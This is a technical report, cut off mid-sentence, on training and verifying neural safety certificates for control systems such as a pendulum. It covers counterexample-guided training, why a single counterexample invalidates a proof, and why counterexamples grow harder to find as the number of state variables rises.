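# Finding and eliminating counterexamples when training neural certificates in high-dimensional state spaces

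## What a neural certificate is and how it is trained

A neural certificate is a neural network that takes in the state of a controlled system, such as a robot or a vehicle, and returns a number. If these numbers satisfy certain inequalities at every state in a stated domain, the system provably stays safe indefinitely or settles at a chosen rest point. The inequalities involve only the present state and the step the system takes from it, so checking them doesn't require simulating the system's whole future.

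The theory of certificate functions is over a century old, but for most of that time control engineers had to build each function by hand. In their survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) attribute this to the lack of a general method that scales. Training a neural network is an attempt to provide one. This produces a good candidate fairly easily, but proving that the candidate is valid is harder, because training uses a finite number of states and the proof has to cover all of them.

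### A pendulum as the running example

Take a rod that a motor at its pivot has to keep upright. Its *state* is the pair x = (θ, ω): the angle from upright and the angular velocity. The state space is therefore two-dimensional. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes. For a rod of mass m, length L and damping b, under gravity g and motor torque u, they are:

dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = (g/L) sin θ − (b/mL²) ω + u/(mL²)

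Gravity tips the rod further over, friction slows it, and the motor applies a torque u. A *control policy* π chooses the torque from the state, u = π(x). Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives the *closed-loop system*, in which the present state alone determines what happens next. Because a digital controller acts in steps, we write this system in discrete time as x(t+1) = f(x(t)), where f includes both the physics and the policy.

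To define safety, we use a *constraint function* h, with h(x) ≤ 0 at acceptable states. If the rod must stay within 0.5 radians of upright, then h(x) = |θ| − 0.5. A safety certificate must also exclude states that satisfy the constraint now but from which a later violation is unavoidable, such as when the rod leans by 0.4 radians and is falling fast.

### The main kinds of certificate

A *Lyapunov function* W proves that a system is stable. Like stored energy, W is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step, so W(f(x)) < W(x) away from the rest point. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stronger version in which W drops by at least a fixed fraction of its value at each step and so approaches zero geometrically. The set of starting states from which the system reaches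 the rest point is called the rest point's *region of attraction*.

A *barrier function* proves that a system starting from any initial state never reaches an unsafe one. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) defines it in continuous time as a function that is at most zero on all initial states, positive on all unsafe states, and decreasing along trajectories wherever it equals zero. Along any trajectory from an initial state to an unsafe one, the function's value would have to rise through zero, which the third condition rules out.

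A *control barrier function* does not require a fixed policy. It requires only that at each state some available input keeps the function from rising faster than a limit, which shrinks as the function's value approaches zero from below and is zero when the value reaches zero. From the inputs that meet this limit, the controller picks the one closest to the input the designer originally wanted.

The *Hamilton-Jacobi value function* comes from reachability analysis, the study of which states a system can get to. Its general form lets a controller play against a hostile disturbance. For a fixed policy and no disturbance it is simpler, and Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define it as the worst constraint value the system will ever meet:

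V(x) = max over t ≥ 0 of h(x(t)), starting from x(0) = x

If the worst value is at most zero, the system never breaks the constraint. The function also satisfies V(x) = max{h(x), V(f(x))}, since the worst value from now on is the larger of the present value and the worst value from the next step on. A neural network will not satisfy this equation exactly at every state, so Yang and colleagues verify two inequalities that follow from it and are enough for safety.

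### The sign convention and the two conditions

Sign conventions and notation differ between papers. Li and colleagues use barrier functions that are positive on the safe side, while Dawson and colleagues use ones that are at or below zero there and call the barrier function h. In this report, V is the certificate, h is the constraint, and V(x) ≤ 0 marks a state x as safe. The states marked safe form the *zero-sublevel set* of V. Barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi value functions fit this convention directly. For a Lyapunov function W, we choose a level c and set V = W − c, so the set contains all states with "energy" up to c.

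The certificate must then satisfy two conditions at every state x in the domain:

1. Constraint satisfaction: if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
2. Forward invariance: if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

Safety follows by induction. If V is at most zero at the starting state, the second condition keeps it at most zero after every later step, and the first condition then ensures that the constraint holds at every state along the way. The induction also requires each next state to lie inside the domain where the conditions have been checked. When that domain is a box around the rest point, Li and colleagues make this an explicit extra requirement.

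Yang and colleagues call the two conditions necessary and sufficient for a set from which the system never breaks the constraint. Sufficiency is what the proof uses. Necessity is doubtful on their own definition, since a set can be perfectly safe and still not invariant, if the system leaves it for other safe states. (A smaller point for anyone comparing papers: Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, print the second condition with strict inequalities, but the set of violations they compute uses the form above.)

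A *counterexample* is a state where one of the conditions fails. Yang and colleagues distinguish two types:

- A *constraint counterexample* has V(x) ≤ 0 but h(x) > 0. The certificate marks as safe a state that already breaks the constraint.
- An *invariance counterexample* has V(x) ≤ 0 but V(f(x)) > 0. The system steps out of the set that it was supposed never to leave.

Suppose the pendulum is at θ = 0.4 and ω = 1.5, a time step lasts 0.05 seconds, and the network outputs V = −0.02. One step later the angle is about 0.475 and the network outputs V = 0.03. Both angles are within the limit of 0.5, but the first state is still a counterexample, of the invariance type, because V becomes positive after one step. A state x is a counterexample exactly when V(x) ≤ 0 and at least one of h(x) and V(f(x)) is positive, which takes a few function evaluations to check. The certificate is valid if and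 only if no such state exists.

### Why a network, and what it costs

The traditional way to compute a Hamilton-Jacobi value function is to solve its equation on a grid. With 100 points per axis, the grid for the pendulum has 10,000 points, which is easy to handle, but the grid for a system with six state variables has a trillion.

*Sum-of-squares* methods avoid the grid by searching for a polynomial whose required inequalities can be written as sums of squares. A sum of squares is never negative, so finding such a polynomial also proves that the inequalities hold. The search is a convex optimisation problem, so any local optimum is also global. The restrictions are severe, though. The dynamics have to be polynomial, which rules out the pendulum's sin θ, and the problem stops being convex when one searches for a controller and a certificate at the same time. Dawson and colleagues also note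 that, with n state variables, the number of terms in a polynomial of degree d grows like n to the power d, while the first layer of a network with d units grows only like n times d. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control* that some simple, globally stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

A neural network handles non-polynomial dynamics, and its size grows modestly with the number of variables. But its weights don't prove that an inequality holds everywhere, so a separate program has to verify it. This problem is NP-hard in general, and in practice the worst cases quickly become unmanageable. Yang and colleagues report that verifying a fairly small network for a system with four state variables took more than two hours.

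The loss is smaller in practice than in theory, because polynomial proofs often fail numerically. Edwards and colleagues describe the usual optimisation-based methods as numerically sensitive and generally unsound. When Chang and colleagues ran a complete check on sum-of-squares Lyapunov functions for their test systems, only the one for the pendulum passed.

### One round of training

Neural certificates are usually trained by *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS, a method that comes from research on writing programs automatically. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) credits Solar-Lezama and colleagues with introducing it in 2006. A learner proposes a candidate certificate and a verifier checks it. If the check fails, the learner uses the resulting counterexample to make its next proposal. For the pendulum, one round goes as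 follows.

To fit the network, the learner draws random states from the domain and computes a loss. The loss at a state is usually the amount by which a certificate condition fails there, or zero if the condition holds. Dawson and colleagues trained a control Lyapunov function for a pendulum on 10,000 states, using a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. For a Hamilton-Jacobi certificate, Yang and colleagues instead begin by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation V(x) = max{h(x), V(f(x))}. They discount the future slightly so that training converges, but even an exact solution of the discounted equation marks too many states as safe. Some counterexamples at this stage therefore come from the discounting and would remain even with a perfect fit.

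For each condition, the verifier checks whether any state violates it. For forward invariance, it searches for an x in the domain with V(x) ≤ 0 and V(f(x)) > 0.

If the verifier returns the state (0.4, 1.5) from the example above as a counterexample, the learner adds it to the training data. The state needs no label because the loss function measures how badly the condition fails there.

During retraining, the loss used by Yang and colleagues pushes V(x) up at a constraint counterexample, so that the network stops marking the state as safe. At an invariance counterexample, it pushes down the difference V(f(x)) − V(x), which is 0.05 in the example. The network then either stops marking the present state as safe or starts marking the next state as safe. If the policy is also being trained, the learner can instead change f by making the motor brake harder.

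Then the verifier must run again over the entire domain, because new weights change V at other states too. The loop stops when the verifier proves both conditions, which is not guaranteed to happen.

### Search and verification

The verifier is slow, and in the set-up of Yang and colleagues each call yields only one counterexample, while a newly trained network usually has a great many. They therefore run a faster *counterexample search* first, which looks for counterexamples in batches, and call the verifier only when the search finds hardly any more. Most current methods do something similar. The search uses random sampling or an optimisation method such as projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient towards larger violations and moves any point that leaves the domain back into it.

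A counterexample found by search is conclusive, since anyone can plug the state in and see the condition fail, but finding none is only weak evidence that the condition holds. The search may never have reached the part of the state space where the condition fails, and Clement and colleagues describe such misses as a regular source of wasted verifier calls. *Neural-NPV Control (2026)*, a method for learning controllers and Lyapunov functions together, ends its first stage when fewer than 1% of the states in the counterexample search violate the condition and the stock of counterexamples has not grown for 100 iterations. That is a sensible point to move on to the next stage, but it does not prove that the condition holds at states the search did not sample.

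A verifier checks whole regions of states at once, so it can also prove that no counterexample exists. Li and colleagues' verifier can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that it ran out of time before reaching either of the other results, so the certificate remains unproven.

A good verifier can return false counterexamples as long as it never misses a real one. Chang and colleagues used dReal, a solver for formulas over real numbers. When dReal finds no solution to the negated condition, none exists. Any solution it does find may be slightly off and not a real counterexample. In that case the learner trains on one unnecessary state, but the final proof is still valid.

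### Origins and present state

Dawson and colleagues trace the idea of a neural Lyapunov function to a 1994 paper by Prokhorov. Serpen framed it as an optimisation problem in 2005, and Noroozi and colleagues demonstrated it in 2008 on simple systems with two and three state variables. Interest returned with the deep learning boom. In 2018 Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a network to find the region of attraction of a pendulum with a given controller, but checked the Lyapunov conditions by sampling.

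*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) was the first work to learn the controller and the Lyapunov function together, and it used dReal in the training loop to prove the result. Chang and colleagues tested it on four systems with up to six state variables. They report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that treats the dynamics as linear near the rest point. The proofs exclude a small ball around the rest point, where numerical error would make the check unreliable, and on two of the systems the team relaxed the conditions slightly so that dReal could handle them.

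The loop has kept the same basic structure since then, and most of the changes have been to its components. The verifier in the tutorial by Li and colleagues first searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent and attempts a proof only if it finds none. It can process tens of thousands of regions in parallel on a graphics processor. In a late 2025 survey of the field, Abate still names scalable methods as an acute need. Clement and colleagues used a verified certificate as a filter on a physical racing car. If the driving policy's next action would lead to a state with V above zero, a backup controller takes over. They report no constraint violations on the track. The proof covers a neural network that approximates the car's dynamics under the backup controller, so it applies to the car only where the network matches those dynamics.

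## Why one counterexample defeats the proof

A safety proof uses induction over time steps. If x(t) is in S, the zero-sublevel set of V, forward invariance puts x(t+1) = f(x(t)) in S too, so a trajectory that starts in S never leaves it. Each step applies the invariance condition to a different state, and we don't know in advance which states a trajectory will visit, so the condition has to hold on all of S. Yang and colleagues state this requirement as "not a single counterexample is allowed".

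Suppose that it fails at one state x* in S, so that f(x*) lies outside S. A trajectory that reaches x* then leaves S at the next step. The induction stops there and can't resume, because the two conditions don't constrain states outside S. The system may still return to S, or f(x*) may be safe even though V places it outside S. But the certificate no longer gives any reason to believe that the system is safe from any starting state whose trajectory passes through x*.

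### How far one fault spreads

Take a system with a single state variable x, the constraint |x| ≤ 1, and the claimed set [−1, 1]. At each step the system multiplies x by 0.9, except that any state in [0.50, 0.51] jumps to 1.5. The faulty interval makes up 0.5% of the set, and the invariance condition holds on the other 99.5%.

We find the starting states that the fault affects by tracing it backwards. A state x reaches the faulty interval in one step if 0.9x lies in it, so x must be between about 0.556 and 0.567. Dividing these bounds by 0.9 again gives the states two steps away, and we repeat the division until the resulting interval lies above 1.

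| Ordinary steps before the jump | Starting states | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 to 0.510 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.556 to 0.567 | 0.0111 |
| 2 | 0.617 to 0.630 | 0.0123 |
| 3 | 0.686 to 0.700 | 0.0137 |
| 4 | 0.762 to 0.777 | 0.0152 |
| 5 | 0.847 to 0.864 | 0.0169 |
| 6 | 0.941 to 0.960 | 0.0188 |

Every trajectory that starts in one of the seven intervals leaves the set. Together, the intervals are about 0.098 wide, which is 4.9% of the set and nearly ten times the width of the faulty interval. From x = 0.95, the system takes six ordinary steps and jumps on the seventh, so a five-step simulation would show nothing wrong.

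The share can be much larger. If the system multiplies x by 0.99 instead of 0.9, its steps near the faulty interval are too short to skip it. Every trajectory that starts between 0.50 and 1 then enters the interval. These starting points make up 25% of the set, although the faulty interval still covers only 0.5% of it.

*Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems* (2019) defines a set as ε-almost-invariant if at most a share ε of its states leave it in one step. Both versions of the example qualify with ε = 0.005. Such a bound limits the share of states that leave in the next step, but not the share that eventually leave. This difference matters for any statistical guarantee that tolerates failures.

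Removing the faulty interval from the claimed set doesn't make the set valid either. The states between 0.556 and 0.567 then step into the removed interval, so they become counterexamples too. The set is valid only once all seven intervals are removed.

### A strict violation is never a single point

If V and f are continuous, a state x with V(x) < 0 and V(f(x)) > 0 cannot be an isolated counterexample. A small enough change to x changes both values too little to alter either sign, so every state in some ball around x is also a counterexample. We therefore can't ignore the fault on the grounds that a real system would almost never land exactly on x.

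In the pendulum example, V was −0.02 at the present state and 0.03 at the next. Suppose that neither V(x) nor V(f(x)) changes by more than 2 per unit of distance between states. Then every state within 0.01 of the original also fails, because V(x) is still at most zero there and V(f(x)) is at least 0.01. A steeper network would allow a smaller ball, but never an empty one. (If V(x) is exactly zero, the argument covers only those nearby states that are themselves in the set.)

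*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026), which concerns networks that estimate a system's state, applies the same reasoning in reverse to show that a strict decrease at one sampled state extends to a neighbourhood of that state. Samples can therefore prove that the decrease holds throughout a region, but only if their neighbourhoods cover all of it.

### Equality on the boundary

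Some of the states that a verifier reports are not counterexamples. The invariance condition fails only if V(f(x)) is strictly positive, but Yang and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear programming solver, a type that can't handle strict inequalities. They therefore search for states with V(x) ≤ 0 and V(f(x)) ≥ 0. This search can return a state x with V(f(x)) = 0. Its successor f(x) lies on the boundary of S, which belongs to S, so the induction still holds.

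Yang and colleagues describe the false report as occurring only if both values are zero, though on their own definition it is enough that the second one is. Either way they consider it rare, and a little further training usually removes it by shrinking the set slightly. Like the false counterexamples from dReal, these reports cost some extra training but don't weaken the final proof. (Numerical tolerances in the solver are a separate matter.)

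This holds for systems that move in steps. In continuous time, the usual test, as *Characterizing Safety* (2019) describes it, checks that the system's velocity at the boundary never points out of the set. Equality can then be a real failure. Let x increase at a constant speed of 1 and let V(x) = x³, so that the claimed set is x ≤ 0. At the boundary x = 0, the rate of change of V is 3x² = 0, but the system still crosses it. For this reason, *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) requires a strict inequality in its barrier condition.

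A ReLU network, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, consists of flat pieces, and its slope is undefined at the borders between them. These borders cause less trouble than the other kind. *Hyperlyve* (2026) proves that for a Lyapunov function of this form, a strict decrease inside every piece is enough for stability, so the verifier can skip the borders.

### The robot dog

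Yang and colleagues give an example of an invalid certificate for a simulated robot dog that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The five state variables are the dog's velocity and two coordinates each for the goal and the obstacle. As part of an earlier system called Agile But Safe, He and colleagues had trained a value function for this task and used it as a safety filter on a real robot, but they had not verified it.

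Yang and colleagues chose a starting state from which the policy eventually violates the constraint, and compared the two networks along the trajectory. The unverified network gave the starting state a negative value, which marks it as safe, but its values rose above zero on the way to the violation. The trajectory therefore contains at least one invariance counterexample, a step at which V goes from at most zero to positive. The verified network gave positive values along the whole trajectory.

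Yang and colleagues chose this single simulated trajectory because it ends up breaking the constraint, so it can't show how often the earlier network was wrong. The verified network had to mark the states leading up to the violation as unsafe, because a valid certificate must be positive at every state from which the modelled system later breaks the constraint. It still marks as safe about 87% of the states that the team's 100-step simulations found to be safe, so it doesn't meet this requirement simply by marking almost every state as unsafe.

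### Can a small failure be harmless?

An engineer might still object that a failure on a tiny region can't matter much, since the system crosses it quickly and the certificate's value falls before and after. For stability, Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, proved that this can be right. They consider a Lyapunov function W in continuous time, on the band of states where W lies between two positive levels c₁ and c₂. The band excludes the rest point and its immediate surroundings. The theorem assumes the following:

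- The band is closed and bounded, and the system's velocity and the slope of W change at a limited rate within it.
- Outside a "bad" set, W falls at a rate faster than aW, for some a > 0.
- Inside the bad set W may rise, but always more slowly than a·c₁.
- The system never stands still anywhere in the band.
- Each connected piece of the bad set has a volume of at most ε, which is below a threshold that depends on the system.

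A weaker kind of convergence still holds. For a system with n state variables, it depends on a margin r = hε^(1/n) + gε, where h and g are constants of the system, so r goes to zero as ε does. If W starts below c₂ − r, it never rises above c₂, and after some finite time it stays below c₁ + r. The system therefore ends up in a small region around the rest point, though not necessarily at it.

The proof relies on the bad set containing a whole ball around every state where W rises. As the state moves, this ball sweeps out a tube that must fit inside one piece of the bad set, so a small piece only has room for a short tube. Since the system has a minimum speed, it must soon leave the piece, and W ends each complete pass lower than it began. If the system could stand still at a bad state, it could stay there forever, however small the piece.

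The theorem tolerates only a small amount of failure. In the worked example of Liu and colleagues, a two-variable system spirals inwards through a band between radius 0.7 and radius 1, with a bad disc of radius 0.01. The disc covers about 0.02% of the band, and its area of 0.000314 is below the threshold of 0.000386. (They define the threshold as the smaller of two numbers but print the larger, 0.000395; the disc's area is below both.) They call the threshold "rather conservative". It is also proportional to the volume of a ball in n − 1 dimensions, with a radius of only 0.0021 in the example, so it is likely to fall steeply as one adds state variables.

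*Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (Chang and Gao, 2021) applies the theorem to learned controllers. Chang and Gao trained a network as a Lyapunov function without the equations of motion, estimating its rate of change from pairs of consecutive states. They divided the state space into cells and tested the centre of each. For a pendulum, they found a sublevel set in which W rises in only a few scattered cells near its centre. When they fitted a function to a controller from a standard reinforcement learning method, so many cells failed that they could find no usable region.

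Chang and Gao also report success on a quadrotor with twelve state variables, but this result is harder to accept as a proof. Even ten cells per axis would give a trillion cells. They report no value for the volume threshold, and their restatement of the theorem leaves out the assumption that the system never stands still, which Liu and colleagues show to be crucial. Chang and Gao's results are good evidence that the controllers are stable, but they don't certify it.

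For systems that move in steps, *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) makes a simpler allowance by waiving the decrease condition inside a small ball around the rest point. A step that starts inside the ball moves the system at most a distance proportional to the ball's radius. If the verified region is large enough to contain any such step, the system keeps returning to the ball and stays close to the rest point. The designer chooses where the condition may fail and knows how far the system can get from there.

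### Why this doesn't carry over to safety

Convergence doesn't guarantee safety, because a trajectory can pass through an unsafe state before it settles. In the one-variable example, the system jumps to 1.5, then resumes multiplying by 0.9 and passes through 1.35, 1.215, 1.094 and 0.984 on its way to zero, without hitting the faulty interval again. Every trajectory that starts in [−1, 1] converges to zero, yet 4.9% of the starting states lead to a violation. The theorem of Liu and colleagues doesn't cover this system, because a jump doesn't sweep out a tube. A digital controller with a coarse time step raises the same problem.

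Safety certificates also lack the extra decrease that would offset a temporary rise. A Lyapunov function falls everywhere outside the bad set, so a small rise is soon reversed. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) points out that Lyapunov-type conditions make every level set invariant, which is far more than safety needs, and that barrier functions avoid this restriction. A Hamilton-Jacobi value function provides even less decrease. By definition, it stays constant along a trajectory until the worst constraint value has passed, so the required decay is missing from large parts of the state space even when the function is exact. None of these results makes a constraint counterexample acceptable, because the system is already in violation there.

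If a Lyapunov function meets all the theorem's assumptions and the constraint holds wherever W ≤ c₂, the theorem guarantees that every trajectory starting with W below c₂ − r is safe. Using this guarantee requires proving that no piece of the bad set exceeds the volume limit. Finding a few small pieces by sampling doesn't prove this, because a larger one may lie between the samples.

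## Why counterexamples are harder to find as state variables are added

The chance that a random sample lands on a counterexample equals the failing region's share of the sampled volume. This share can fall extremely fast as state variables are added, even if the failing region stays just as wide. Yang and colleagues write that counterexamples "become extremely sparse in high-dimensional spaces" and count this among the three main obstacles to scaling their method. The claim holds for failing regions that are small in every direction, but some are large in at least one direction.

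### The chance of a hit

Take the box [−1, 1]^d, where d is the number of state variables, and suppose that a condition fails in one ball of radius r inside it. A uniform sample from the box hits the ball with probability

p = v(d) · (r/2)^d, where v(d) = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1)

Here v(d) is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial (for even d, the denominator is simply (d/2)!). The first hit takes 1/p samples on average. For a ball of radius 0.1, this gives:

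| State variables | Chance per sample | Expected samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79% | 127 |
| 4 | 0.0031% | 32,000 |
| 6 | 8 in 100 million | 12 million |
| 12 | 3 in 10^16 | 3 × 10^15 |

Each added variable cuts the chance that a random sample lands in the ball by a factor of roughly 20, because the ball is only a tenth as wide as the box and doesn't fill the corners of a cube drawn around it. At a million states per second, the first hit takes 12 seconds on average with six variables and 97 years with twelve. If each sample has probability p of hitting the ball, there is a 37% chance of having missed it after 1/p samples, and reaching a 95% chance of a hit takes about three times as many.

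Even the largest ball that fits in the box fills less of it as d grows, from 79% for d = 2 to 0.03% for d = 12. If a certificate's claimed safe set is this ball, only about one in 3,000 uniform samples from the 12-dimensional box lands in it, and the rest can't be counterexamples. A search should therefore draw its starting states from the claimed set.

The radius of the failing ball depends on how badly the condition fails. For forward invariance, we can measure the violation at a state x by

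g(x) = min{−V(x), V(f(x))}

which is positive if V marks x as safe and its successor as unsafe. Let L be a *Lipschitz constant* of g, meaning that g changes by at most L per unit of distance. As in the pendulum example, a violation of size g(x) then guarantees a failing ball of radius g(x)/L.

So training can make the remaining counterexamples harder to find. Suppose it reduces the worst violation from 0.1 to 0.01 while L stays at 1. The guaranteed ball shrinks to a tenth of its radius, and the chance of hitting it falls by a factor of 100 with two variables, a million with six and a trillion with twelve. (The real failing region may be larger than this ball.)

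### Covering the space with a grid

We can check one state in every part of the box instead of relying on chance to find a counterexample. If the condition holds by a large enough margin at each of these states, we can use a Lipschitz constant to prove that it holds throughout the box.

One way to rule out counterexamples is to divide the box into cells of width w and evaluate g at each centre. The corners of a cell are the points farthest from its centre, at a distance of w√d/2. If g is below −Lw√d/2 at a centre, it can't reach zero anywhere in that cell. If this is true of every cell, the box contains no counterexample.

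Cells 0.1 wide give 20 per axis and 20^d in total. The distance to the corners also grows with d, so the same cells need a larger margin. If the margin can't grow, the cells have to shrink, as the last column shows for L = 1:

| State variables | Cells 0.1 wide | Margin they need | Cells needed at a margin of 0.071 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.071 | 400 |
| 6 | 64 million | 0.122 | 1.7 billion |
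| 12 | 4 × 10^15 | 0.173 | 1.9 × 10^20 |

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) relies on this kind of coverage to prove that, with probability at least ρ, a system with random disturbances reaches a goal without entering an unsafe state. It starts from an existing type of certificate whose value is at most 1 at every initial state, is at least 1/(1−ρ) at every unsafe state, and decreases on average at each step. The verifier checks the decrease at the centre of each cell and requires an extra margin proportional to the cell's size and to the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy.

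For ρ = 99.9999%, the certificate must rise from 1 to a million between the initial and the unsafe states. If the two sets are one unit apart, its Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999, and the grid becomes impossibly fine. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. This makes the decrease condition somewhat harder to satisfy, but they find that the benefit of the smaller rise outweighs this, and they report proofs for probabilities up to 99.9999%.

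They also compute tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constants. Finding a network's smallest Lipschitz constant is intractable, so a verifier has to use an upper bound. A bound that is twice too large halves the allowed cell width, which multiplies the number of cells by 4 with two state variables, by 64 with six and by 4,096 with twelve.

Scaling up the certificate doesn't help, because multiplying V by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten. The sample spacing we need depends on their ratio, which is a distance. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) face this problem in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, where they require a barrier function to have a margin on both sides of its boundary. If the safe and unsafe samples lie close together, the function must change steeply between them, and a steeper function needs denser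 samples. They therefore leave a buffer zone between the two groups where they don't require a safe margin. This allows a smoother function but shrinks the set it certifies.

Lindemann and colleagues also avoid covering a whole box. They take states from recorded demonstrations, draw a small ball around each, and use the union of these balls as the domain. The samples then cover the domain by construction. But with twelve variables, even a million balls of radius 0.1 fill less than a billionth of the box [−1, 1]^12, so the method is useful only if the system can be kept within the region the demonstrations visit.

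This test can't prove a certificate valid if the certificate has no margin, however fine the grid is. The exact Hamilton-Jacobi value function can lack a margin because its value can stay constant from one step to the next, so a state on the boundary of the claimed set can step to another state on the boundary. The trained network has to be slightly more conservative than the exact function, so that the system moves from the boundary to strictly inside the set.

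Coverage also needs a finite Lipschitz constant. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), which concerns learned models of a system's dynamics, gives an example without one. If the true and learned dynamics both had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.80, the samples in that example would rule out a model error of 4.2. An error of that size exists anyway, because the true system's behaviour changes abruptly at a wall. A check that assumed a finite Lipschitz constant would likewise miss the one-variable system's jump from the interval [0.50, 0.51] to 1.5.

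The uniform grid is a worst case, because large parts of the domain often satisfy the condition by a wide margin and can be checked with larger cells. Badings and colleagues split a cell only if the check fails there and could pass on smaller cells. Li and colleagues' verifier splits only the boxes that its bounds leave undecided. Splitting selectively can greatly reduce computation, depending on the certificate, but where the margin is small, the number of cells can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

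### Failures that stay wide in some directions

All of these hitting probabilities assume that the failing region is narrow in every direction. Suppose a condition fails whenever the first two variables lie within 0.1 of a fixed point, whatever the other variables are. The failing region then fills 0.79% of the box for any d, so random search takes 127 samples on average to find it, even with twelve variables.

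In general, a region's share of the state space depends on how many directions it is narrow in. With twelve state variables, a region that is narrow in four of them takes up the same share as the ball in the row for d = 4, or about 1 in 32,000.

Such failures are plausible in systems made of loosely connected parts. For example, six separate pendulums have twelve state variables in total. If each pendulum has its own certificate and the first one's fails near some angle and velocity, it fails there regardless of the states of the other five. A fault in a constraint that limits only one or two variables might also extend across the rest. But the certificate usually depends on every variable, so the set {V(x) ≤ 0} can limit how far the failing region extends in directions that don't affect the fault. We can't tell from geometry alone which shape is more common in trained networks.

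### The zone near the boundary

Invariance counterexamples can only occur near the boundary of the claimed set, since the system has to cross that boundary in one step. As variables are added, the region near the boundary takes up a larger share of the set's volume. If the set is a d-dimensional ball, the outer 5% of its radius contains a share 1 − 0.95^d of its volume, which is 10% for d = 2, 26% for d = 6 and 46% for d = 12. Nearly half of all uniform samples from a twelve-dimensional ball therefore land close to its surface, but most of them may still miss a small failing patch because the surface is large too.

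This limits a method for saving samples. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use the fact that a state deep inside the claimed set has further to go before it can leave. At every sample, they check that V(f(x)) ≤ (1−α)V(x) − δ, for some decay rate α between 0 and 1 and a margin δ. They then divide the set into bands by the value of V. To prove invariance, every state in a band whose highest value is γ ≤ 0 must have a sample within the distance

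ε = (δ + (1−α)|γ|) / (L_V · L_f)

where L_V and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate and the closed-loop dynamics. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.02 and L_V · L_f = 2, the distance is 0.01 in the band that touches the boundary, where γ = 0. In a band with γ = −0.2 it is 0.1. The spacing there can be ten times wider, which divides the number of samples per unit of volume by 100 with two variables and by a million with six.

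Mulagaleti and Del Prete show better sample efficiency on a numerical example. But as variables are added, a growing share of the set lies near the boundary, where samples must stay closely spaced. If only the outer 5% of a ball's radius needed close spacing, thinning out the samples elsewhere could save up to 90% of them with two variables but at most 54% with twelve. The number of remaining samples still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

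### When a small failing set lies close to most states

In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a region that random samples almost never hit can still be a short distance from most of them, because of an effect called *concentration of measure*. If this effect applied to neural certificates, a search that starts at a random state and moves towards larger violations would have to move only a short distance to reach a counterexample.

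*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) studies a classification problem simple enough to analyse mathematically. A network has to tell which of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. The paper proves that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For μ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is about 2.33.

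The proof starts with the errors arranged as far as possible from the other points on the sphere. This arrangement is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a plane. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so for large n almost all points lie close to the equator, whichever way we draw it. A cap that contains 1% of the sphere must therefore extend to within about 2.33/√n of the equator, so most points are close to the cap.

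For an error share of 1%, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10 in 500 dimensions, where two random points are typically 1.41 apart. It gives 0.67 in twelve dimensions and 0.95 in six, so the errors there are not especially close. For the much smaller error shares in the table of hitting probabilities, the formula is uninformative because it gives 2.1 for d = 6 and 2.3 for d = 12, more than the sphere's diameter of 2. In 500 dimensions, the nearest error would be within about 0.36 of a typical point even if the error share were 3 in 10^16.

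Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million new random points, but a gradient search along the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training with fewer dimensions, the search found errors with 100 dimensions, at a distance of about 0.7, but none with 90 or fewer. The networks with 90 or fewer dimensions may still have made errors that the search missed.

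Random samples also failed to reveal errors in a simpler network from the same study. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly if and only if each coefficient lies between 1/1.3² and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside this range. Yet it again made no mistakes on 20 million random points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 10^−20. (The caption of the accompanying graph gives 394 wrong coefficients and a rate of 10^−11, which doesn't change the conclusion.) A random point mixes all 500 coordinates, so the errors in the coefficients mostly cancel out, and the network misclassifies only points that lie mainly along the axes with wrong coefficients.

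For concentration to help a local search, three things have to be true:

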